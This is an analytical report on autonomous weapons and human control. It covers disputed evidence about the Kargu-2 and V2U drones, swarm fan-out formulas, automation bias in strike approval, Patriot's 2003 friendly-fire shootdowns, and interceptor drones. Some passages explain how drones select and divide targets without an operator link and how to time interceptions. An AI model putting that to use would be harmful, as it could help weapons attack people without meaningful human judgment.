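Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks enemy radars by itself, avoids most of these problems. Few battlefield objects transmit like an air-defence radar, and those that do are mostly military equipment, so almost everything the Harpy detects is a valid target. Ramos similarly concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. There is good evidence of what the Harpy can do, and the only doubt is whether to call it an autonomous weapon.

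The case that made autonomous weapons famous is much weaker. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described the offensive that the Government of National Accord launched in March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

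Many news outlets took this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel had not claimed that. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and the sentence about programming describes a capability without saying that the weapons used it. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* adds that the panel did not establish whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode.

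The sources are also thin. A footnote to that part of the panel's report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* objects that the panel worked mostly at a distance and that only someone with equipment to intercept the radio traffic could know the drones were flying without an operator.

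The drone's maker, STM, denies it. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the press that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, a Turkish official named Demir says that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. But STM had an obvious interest in denying it, and The Independent quotes an earlier company description of the Kargu as using machine-learning object classification "to select and engage targets". The Kargu-2 may well have been able to select targets, but no public evidence shows that it did so in Libya.

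### The V2U and the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia

The evidence on Russia's V2U is better because Ukrainian specialists have taken the drone apart. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeats this claim and describes the drone's computer module, an American Nvidia Jetson Orin. The drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and recognises terrain to navigate without satellites.

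The strongest evidence comes from V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in 2025. According to CSIS, those recovered in June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved a strike while they were in flight. The missing modem alone doesn't prove that the V2U selects targets, since a drone could also fly blind to fixed coordinates, but its recognition software makes selection the likelier explanation. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Its technical case relies on Ukrainian analysis, and Ukraine has reasons to emphasise the danger.

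The most striking incident is less convincing. CSIS reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route when they detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But the drones that Ukraine examined over the next two months still had modems, and Ukrainian intelligence indicated that a pilot could fly the V2U like an FPV drone, according to Calibre Defence. So a person may have redirected the group.

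Estimates of scale are uncertain too. In June 2025 ISW relayed a report that Russia was launching 30 to 50 such drones a day in test groups of two to six. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, about two to four times the roughly 400 launches CSIS reports for the better-known Lancet in September 2025. Yet ISW also concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale, so either the launch figure was too high or a large number of launches were being described as tests.

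In July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that it had picked its own target, most likely the station's propane tanks. Wreckage from this and other strikes in the region contained Nvidia modules but no communication antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable.

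Readable code is stronger evidence than anything published about Libya, because investigators can see what the software looks for instead of inferring it from the drone's behaviour. The choice of propane tanks is still an inference, and all the investigators were Ukrainian. If they are right, the drone may have correctly identified something on its target list rather than made a recognition error, and the people who wrote the list and sent the drone to a petrol station would be responsible for the deaths.

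The evidence is weaker for another Russian case, the Shahed MS001. A Ukrainian general said this version of the Iranian-designed long-range drone identifies targets on its own, and it also carries a Jetson module. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* includes Nvidia's response that it sells these modules to students, developers and start-ups and does not offer them in Russia. The module gives the drone spare computing power, but its presence doesn't show what that power is used for.

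### Ukrainian trials and the human decision

*Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a New Scientist report in which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi describes a Ukrainian experiment near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched it, chose targets and attacked. His team later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Nobody watched the attacks because the link was gone, and other weapons could have caused some of the damage. Kokhanovskyi says the trial took place about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but that timing fits poorly with the main counter-offensive in 2023. Ukraine has not adopted the technique widely.

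In May 2025 Ukraine announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to minister Mykhailo Fedorov, can find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was.

In Ukraine, people still mostly choose the targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that all systems then on the battlefield "largely" had a human in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Human control is a matter of practice more than law. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and that its forces wanted as much autonomy as possible, with human input limited to the decision to engage.

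Ukrainian forces also use the term "human in the loop" loosely. CSIS describes operators who can override automatic functions, which is usually called a human on the loop. An operator can override a drone only while the link works, and jamming of that link is the main reason for automating the drone.

### Approval as a setting

Some weapons could apparently select targets already, but their users keep a person involved in the decision. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another through the company's Lattice software, but they wait for an operator's approval. Just Security attributes this requirement to system design and operating procedure.

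An army can lift a restriction in software or procedure much faster than it could develop a new weapon, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Investigators can see that a wrecked drone has no modem, but a drone with a working radio looks the same whether or not its operator had to approve the strike. The V2U is the closest public example of such a change, since Russia went from drones with modems to drones without them in three to five months. It is unknown whether Russia also changed the targeting software in that time.

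Lifting the restriction quickly does not make the weapon reliable. Just Security attributes such restrictions partly to remaining technical weaknesses, including hacking, unintended attacks and unexpected interactions with the environment. An army that has always required approval does, however, collect useful data on these weaknesses, because it learns something about the software's error rate each time an operator accepts or rejects a proposed target. If operators rejected half of the proposals, the army would have a strong argument for keeping the operators. If they rejected one in a thousand, commanders short of operators would have a strong argument for removing them, but only in the kinds of area where the army had gathered the data.

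### Does lock-on lead to target selection?

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that terminal guidance is a first step towards machines that choose whom to kill. The technical step is short, since a lock-on module already has the camera, computer and steering, and a search drone adds a recognition network and a strike rule. ZIR's maker sells a kit that detects and locks onto targets, and is openly working towards a system that flies, detects and attacks by itself. With open-source autopilot software, operators can already upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone.

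Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, shows an intermediate stage of autonomy. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. Just Security adds that operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. The software took over part of the job as a fallback, on airfields where almost every large object was a valid target.

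But many armies and manufacturers have stopped at lock-on for years. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, has a basic homing system that follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, according to CSIS. The Lancet has had automatic lock-on since 2023, but CSIS still describes it as a human-in-the-loop system in which a ground station selects the target. The Harpy could select targets decades before cheap drones could hold a lock on a moving truck, so target selection need not come after lock-on.

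The Molniya now appears to be changing. The picture with Katola's article shows an AI-equipped Molniya that Ukrainian forces had shot down over Zaporizhzhia. If the July drone was of the same type, Russia has put target selection on an airframe it already makes in large numbers, and moving from lock-on to selection mainly took a better computer and new software.

Once a drone has lock-on, target selection is therefore easy to add, but not required. The main reason to add it is that the link can fail before a pilot has seen a target. Errors discourage armies from adding it, because a drone that attacks friendly vehicles or wastes half its strikes is a poor weapon even for an army that cares little about civilians. Armies would have less reason to hold back if recognition improved or if they decided to tolerate more mistakes.

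These drones don't need a general AI system. Russia adapts open-weight language models for other military uses, but the V2U searches with a small vision network and a fixed set of things to look for, so only a limit on autonomy itself would cover it.

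## How many drones one person can control

Even where radio links work, the smallest drones can each take up to six people to control and maintain unless they follow a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Armies want one person to control many drones. Researchers call the number of machines one operator can control at once the fan-out, and they had a formula for it long before the war in Ukraine.

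### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, considered a robot that an operator instructs and then ignores. It works well for a while, until it meets an obstacle or finishes what it was told to do. The time it lasts is its neglect time, NT. The operator then needs some interaction time, IT, to get it working again. Each robot therefore occupies the operator for IT seconds out of every NT + IT, and the operator has room for

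fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A drone that manages alone for 50 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of attention (its interaction time) takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so one person can control six. An FPV pilot steers all the time, so the neglect time is near zero and the pilot can control only one drone. Engineers can raise the number by making the drone more autonomous, which lengthens neglect time, or easier to instruct, which shortens interaction time.

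Olsen and Goodrich warned that how long a robot can be left alone and how long each interaction takes affect each other. A very independent robot may need such elaborate instructions that the operator gains nothing, and an operator with more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes longer. The task can also set the limit, because a third robot adds nothing when there are only two targets. Olsen and Wood worked out how to measure the number of robots one person can control in *Fan-out*. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used neglect tolerance to study how operators can use their free time to manage several robots.

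The formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one has to wait. An operator may also fail to notice that a drone needs help at all. If WT is the waiting time per interaction, the formula becomes

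fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With ten seconds of waiting, the operator in the example can control 50 / 20 + 1 = 3.5 drones instead of six, and even this is an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and an operator at the limit of the original formula is busy all the time. Keeping to 70 per cent would cut six drones to about four, even without any waiting.

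In one experiment, 12 people, nine of them reserve officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with the computer's recommendations, and a version that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

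Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one, happened because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. Even for the version that fired by itself, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. The people who received recommendations did badly because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. With only three people per version, the exact percentages mean little, but the finding that automation does not keep an operator attentive is important for human supervision of weapons.

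### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Both formulas assume that each drone works alone and needs its own share of attention. A swarm avoids this limit because the drones coordinate with one another and the operator deals with the group. Each drone in a military swarm has to share information, adapt to losses and take part in decisions, so that no single failure stops the group. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov complains that people routinely use the word "swarm" for large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* similarly distinguishes military swarms from drone light shows, which follow pre-programmed routes under central control.

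The drones first need to share their positions and what their sensors have detected. They then need a rule for dividing the work. One simple rule is an auction, in which each drone sends the others a bid for each target, such as the minutes it would need to get there. The drone with the lowest bid takes that target, both drop out, and the remaining drones bid again.

Suppose drone A is 2 minutes from a gun and 3 from a truck, and drone B is 3 minutes from the gun and 6 from the truck. A's bid of 2 is the lowest, so A takes the gun and B has to take the truck, for a total flying time of 8 minutes. The opposite assignment would have taken only 6. The rule can miss the best solution, but it is quick, needs little data and can handle losses. If A is shot down, it stops sending messages, so the gun goes back into the auction and B can take it.

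Drones can also divide targets without bidding. Britain's Brimstone missile, which is more than 20 years old, can attack in salvoes in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target and the second takes the next. The Russian V2U drone does something similar using wings of different colours, according to The Straits Times. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the second, and if the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow.

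Searching works much the same way. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), a user marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the drones exchange data to divide the search. At worst, the swarm does as well as a single drone. These rules only compare distances, priorities and areas covered, so they don't require a general AI system.

Swarms differ in how much they leave to the operator:

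| System | People decide | Drones decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Area, targets, order to strike | Route and coordination while circling |
| Swarmer's software (Ukraine), usual mission | Area and targets | When and how each bomber releases its load |
| V2U (Russia) | Area and list of target types, before launch | Which objects to attack, in what order, and who takes over after a miss |

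Choosing which drone attacks a target is different from choosing the target. If a person has chosen the targets, a swarm that divides them among its drones can still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The V2U makes both choices. A rule on swarms that ignored this difference would either ban harmless coordination or allow machines to choose targets.

### One commander and a hundred robots

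The best evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that tested swarms in mock towns at US Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where their team used up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles.

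The commander sat in a building out of sight of the robots and saw the town in a virtual reality headset. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of tactics, such as surveying a building or cordoning it off. The commander started parts of the plan and added new tactics as information came in. Software could then choose suitable vehicles nearby, each of which planned its own route. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. On one day, a plan for 91 vehicles contained eight tactics. In the fan-out formula, the commander therefore had about eight things to look after at the start, rather than 91. That is a better fit with older research, including Adams's early thesis work, which found that workload rose with the number of ground robots, according to IEEE Spectrum.

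The team estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) crossed the threshold for overload. But during the 35 minutes when distinguished visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible in the air, the commander was overloaded 16 per cent of the time. The longest unbroken overload came shortly afterwards and lasted three and a half minutes, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active.

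The result applies to a narrow group of people, since both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload, which one commander ranked as the heaviest part of the workload. Each commander also had help from colleagues, who changed batteries and watched for safety problems. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five separate human roles in another OFFSET team.

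The experiment also made target recognition easy. Printed codes stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives, and vehicles looked up the meaning of each code they read. OFFSET therefore shows that one trained person can direct a hundred robots around a town, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that person could judge a hundred possible targets.

### Swarms in Ukraine

Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, is the main source of combat experience. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainian troops had used the software in more than 70,000 operations, and Swarmer (2026) put the total at over 100,000. UNITED24 Media, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports more than a hundred swarm operations. Even if that count is several times too low, swarm attacks probably made up only a small share of Swarmer's total.

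The swarms are also small. A Ukrainian officer's unit typically flies three drones, one for reconnaissance and two to strike, while other units have used up to eight, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Tests have reached 25. A planner, an operator and a navigator can carry out a mission that would otherwise need nine people. The operator controls three drones, but the crew as a whole still has one person per drone. That is a large reduction from three people per drone for an army short of pilots.

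Better software would not help much for now. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), Kupriienko says that one operator could control 20 or more drones, but that real numbers are lower, mainly because preparing each drone takes physical work. Early missions also overloaded the radio networks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

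Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief said in May 2026 that swarm projects were not yet large-scale but could be deployed on a massive scale in the coming years, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). In the same article, the head of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1 guidance module, called swarms "completely overrated", though his company sells a different kind of autonomy. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* agrees that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale, but warns against concluding that they have no value. There is some evidence for that warning, as an operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones.

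People still choose the targets. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, told blue News that after the drones reach an area, either pilots attack by hand or operators select targets and the drones carry out the attack. He said the company did not yet trust the technology to judge a target's relevance. So far, automating flight and coordination has let Ukraine use fewer crew, and it could still do so under a limit that required a person to choose each target.

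### American contests and demonstrations

The Pentagon wants one person to be able to control more drones. In January 2026 it launched a contest worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would let one operator direct many kinds of unmanned vehicle. Companies that fail a round are eliminated, and the evaluators measure, among other things, whether the software reduces the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish the results after the contest ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

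The contest is mainly an attempt to shorten interaction time. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when the contest opened, wanted commanders to state desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of working through menus. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) reported that at least two successful entries included an open-source OpenAI model. People familiar with the matter said the model would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. A translator would count as a tool under most tool-only proposals, but a translation error could still send a swarm to the wrong place.

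Swarm Aero (2026) says that its Legion software let one operator command seven different platforms, from finding targets to assessing the damage, at a US Navy exercise off Florida in 2026. It also says that all three live shots hit, but a weapon that hits half the time would do that one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of accuracy. The company's chief executive spoke of one operator commanding "dozens" of machines, but the company's results list seven platforms and dozens of sensors.

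### When approval becomes nominal

An operator who approves each strike can control many drones as long as targets are rare. Suppose each drone proposes a target every four minutes, crews replace lost drones, and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge a proposal properly. One person can keep up with 16 drones. Ukraine's swarms of three to eight are well below that. With more than 16, the army has to decide what happens to the proposals that nobody had time to check.

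The consequences depend on how reliable the software is. In the earlier search drone example, 51 per cent of the alarms were false. A careful operator who approved only a tenth of the false alarms cut the share of wrong strikes to about 10 per cent. The table applies those figures to larger swarms.

| Drones per operator | Proposals per minute | Time for each | Strikes per minute if unchecked proposals lapse | Strikes per minute if they go ahead | Share of strikes that are wrong if they go ahead |
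|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 24 s | 1.3 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 12 s | 2.1 | 3.1 | 23% |
| 40 | 10 | 6 s | 2.1 | 8.1 | 40% |
| 100 | 25 | 2.4 s | 2.1 | 23.1 | 47% |

If unchecked proposals lapse, the share of wrong strikes stays at 10 per cent, but drones beyond the sixteenth add nothing. If they go ahead unchecked, a hundred drones make about 12 correct strikes a minute instead of two, but almost half of all strikes are wrong. The extra correct strikes would tempt a commander, particularly one who expects few civilians in the area. An operator who presses "approve" 25 times a minute is formally in the loop, but the results are nearly the same as with no operator.

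A veto makes this problem harder to see, because silence counts as consent. The self-firing version in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment gave operators 30 seconds to object, more time than much of air defence allows. Yet most of the waiting in that experiment came from problems that operators had not noticed, and they cannot veto a shot they have not noticed.

Even when they have time, operators may accept the software's suggestions without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. As an illustration, if the operator in the 10-drone row trusted the software enough to approve half of the false alarms rather than a tenth, the share of wrong strikes would rise from 10 to 35 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell list automation bias among the drawbacks of highly automated systems, but they measured waiting time, not how often people approved a bad shot. The OFFSET study did not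 test this either. There is good reason to expect the bias in swarm operators, but these experiments do not show how large it would be.

An army could test whether operators actually assess targets before approving them by automatically logging how long they take per decision and how often they refuse. A very low refusal rate can mean either excellent software or an inattentive operator, so the army would also have to insert known false targets and count how many the operator catches.

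### One decision for a whole group

Defenders of large swarms can answer that nobody needs to approve 25 strikes a minute, because one decision can cover a whole group of targets. Commanders already order artillery fire on tank formations without approving each shell. The Pentagon's directive similarly lets an operator select a specific target group and leave the weapon to choose targets within it.

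The argument works well for a formation in the open. If a scout drone shows ten tanks together, the operator can judge all ten at a glance, and can be more certain they are military because they are travelling together. Ten drones can then divide the tanks among themselves by auction without adding to the operator's work. A swarm may carry out the operator's choice more accurately than a single missile does, because the scout can keep watching while the others attack.

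It works less well once the targets move among similar objects. Suppose an operator watches soldiers load ten vans and selects all ten, and the vans then join a road with 40 others of the same model. Drones that have followed each van without interruption can still attack the right ones. If they lose track and search again by appearance, all 50 vans match, and four out of five strikes would hit the wrong van even though the operator chose correctly.

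The group of targets also has to stay closed. If the swarm may attack an eleventh tank that drives up, or replace a destroyed target with a new one it finds, the operator has approved a kind of target within an area, as with a V2U. Software could keep the list closed by refusing to add objects after approval and dropping any target the drones lose sight of. The swarm would then miss opportunities to attack, most of all under jamming, when the drones have the most trouble sharing what they see.

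Group approval therefore reduces an operator's workload when targets come in clusters that the drones can keep in view. It does little when single vehicles appear one after another over a wide area, because each requires a new decision. An army with a hundred drones and one operator then has to let proposals lapse, add operators or let the swarm select its own targets. If each operator handled 16 drones, seven could check the proposals from a hundred, which is fewer people than Ukraine used to need for a mission with three drones.

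## Defence against drones and missiles when seconds are short

A defender who lets an incoming drone through may lose a power station or a gun crew, whereas an attacker who passes up a possible target loses only an opportunity. The time available to respond is the detection distance divided by the drone's speed. A drone detected 2 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds at 180 kilometres an hour and in 14 seconds at 500. If a person needs 8 seconds to check each target and approve a shot, there is time for five engagements at the lower speed and one at the higher.

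### What earlier detection buys

Russia's propeller-driven long-range Shahed drones fly at 150 to 180 kilometres an hour, and newer jet-powered versions reach 300 to 400, according to Centrum.cz's *Raketa za 30 milionů je minulost*. The table shows how long a drone takes to arrive and how many 8-second approvals fit into that time.

| Detection range | 180 km/h | 400 km/h | 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
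| 2 km | 40 s, 5 approvals | 18 s, 2 approvals | 14 s, 1 approval |
| 10 km | 200 s, 25 approvals | 90 s, 11 approvals | 72 s, 9 approvals |
| 20 km | 400 s, 50 approvals | 180 s, 22 approvals | 144 s, 18 approvals |

The weapon also needs time to reach its target. Suppose an interceptor drone starts from the place it protects and flies straight at the attacker. If the defence detects the attacker at distance *D*, the attacker flies at speed *v*, the interceptor flies at speed *u*, and they must meet at least a distance *d* from the protected place, the defender has to launch within

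*t* = (*D* − *d*(1 + *v*/*u*)) / *v*

Suppose an attacker flies at 400 kilometres an hour, and an interceptor flying at 350 must hit it at least 3 kilometres away. A defender who detects the attacker at 20 kilometres has two minutes to decide, but one who detects it at 8 kilometres has only 14 seconds. Below about 6.4 kilometres, even an instant launch comes too late, so removing human approval would not help. If approval takes 8 seconds, it decides the outcome against a single drone only when the defence first detects the drone between about 6.4 and 7.3 kilometres away. But if ten drones arrive together and one person approves the launches in turn, the last approval comes after 80 seconds, and waiting for it can prevent an interception even when the drones are detected about 15 kilometres away. More operators or better radar would reduce this problem.

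Ukraine's mobile fire groups, crews with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles, have the least time. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Because the jet versions are only two to three times as fast, a tenfold drop means the crews must also be noticing the drones later or have them in reach for a shorter stretch of flight. Centrum.cz reports that jet drones cruise at 4 to 7 kilometres rather than 100 to 500 metres, and at that greater height engine sound reaches the ground late and from a misleading direction.

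### Automatic modes on warships

Navies faced this problem decades ago. By the radio horizon formula, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 92 seconds, and at 700 metres a second it arrives in 39 seconds.

Aegis, the radar and missile control system on American cruisers and destroyers, has modes ranging from manual control to firing by itself at anything that meets criteria the crew set in advance. Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, is the last line of defence. A subsonic missile crosses the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so in automatic mode Phalanx searches, assesses the threat, fires and checks the result without an order.

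Navies accepted these modes because the alternative was to lose the ship. The crew also stays beside the weapon, can switch it off, and normally turns on the automatic mode only when it expects an attack. Even so, in 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and several rounds struck the Missouri.

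The worst accident happened even though a person made the decision to fire. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing, and the captain gave the order to fire. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents, includes the Vincennes as a case.

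### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented failure of an automatic mode on land involved Patriot, the US Army's missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Once a person had authorised Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle. That suited a weapon meant for a nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot operates in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left crews too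 little time to control each engagement by hand. The Army switched to automatic and was confident in the results after the war.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes on radars and shot it down in self-defence, killing both men on board. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. Some days later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. The interceptor searched for the false target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

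The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable success. But two of the 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, which is the 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so the two shootdowns also amount to one error per 20,500 flights. Both rates are correct, and they differ because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights. An accurate search drone can be wrong half the time for the same reason.

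Patriot's operating rules had therefore not been designed for the conditions its software met. The board found that crews ran a largely automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks, and that their training had taught them to trust the software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the Army had sent the batteries to Iraq expecting such attacks. The board also blamed the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and poor data links that left some batteries nearly isolated. A person approving each shot would have had the same faulty data but more time to question it.

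General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the crews' performance, was concerned about a lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley argues that this was predictable, and he had warned the Army about it in 1992. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and their own skills fade while they watch. The Army also cut its crews' training and experience after 1991. The rules required "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience users and developers considered the rule satisfied if somebody sat at the console. He concludes that a badly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one.

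After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Patriot was not fired again in that war, though there were also no more ballistic missiles to stop. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

### An interceptor drone's engagement

Ukraine faces far more targets than Patriot did in 2003. In April 2024 Ukraine's Brave1 cluster opened a competition for interceptor drones that could hit targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour and 1,500 metres high. The early models were adapted FPV drones. By June 2026 software handled about 95 per cent of an interception, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, which does not say what the percentage measures. In its description, the operator selects the target and authorises the engagement, and the interceptor calculates its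 course, recognises the target drone and steers itself in.

Manufacturers' descriptions of two newer systems show which steps humans perform. RBC-Ukraine described F-Drones' LITAVR in July 2026, before its combat trials, and LB.ua's *WIY Drones представила автономну систему перехоплення повітряних цілей* (2026) described a system from WIY Drones in September.

| Step | LITAVR | WIY Drones |
|---|---|---|
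| Radar cue | Any type of radar sends the target's coordinates | A shared platform combines radar and other sensors |
| Choice of target | Operator, by pressing Start | Operator |
| Launch and pursuit | Machine | Machine, without satellite navigation |
| Optical lock | Machine | Machine, with a thermal camera at the end |
| Permission to strike | Operator, by pressing Intercept | Pilot confirms the target |
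| Strike | Machine | Pilot detonates the charge by hand |

WIY Drones says that automatic detonation has passed its internal tests but needs further work. With it, the operator would choose the target at the start and supervise the rest, and the weapon would still attack only that target.

A few hundred metres from its target, LITAVR slows down and follows it, giving the operator time to decide whether to permit the attack. It can do this only behind a target slower than itself. An interceptor that flies at 350 kilometres an hour can follow a propeller-driven Shahed, but it has to meet a jet drone head-on. At a combined speed of 750 kilometres an hour, the two close the last 300 metres in 1.4 seconds. The operator would then have to give permission before the final approach, based on the radar track rather than a close-up picture. Faster attackers therefore require an earlier human decision,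 but they don't necessarily rule one out.

### Costs, volumes and interception rates

An interceptor costs $1,000 to $2,000, according to Defence24. That is far less than a Lancet, which may cost $68,000, but about as much as a basic Molniya at about $1,500, according to estimates in Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). Centrum.cz reports that one medium-range AMRAAM missile costs 25 to 30 million Czech crowns, well over a million dollars, and a Patriot PAC-3 up to 100 million crowns. Even if ten of the $1,000 to $2,000 interceptors failed for each one that hit, a kill would cost $11,000 to $22,000.

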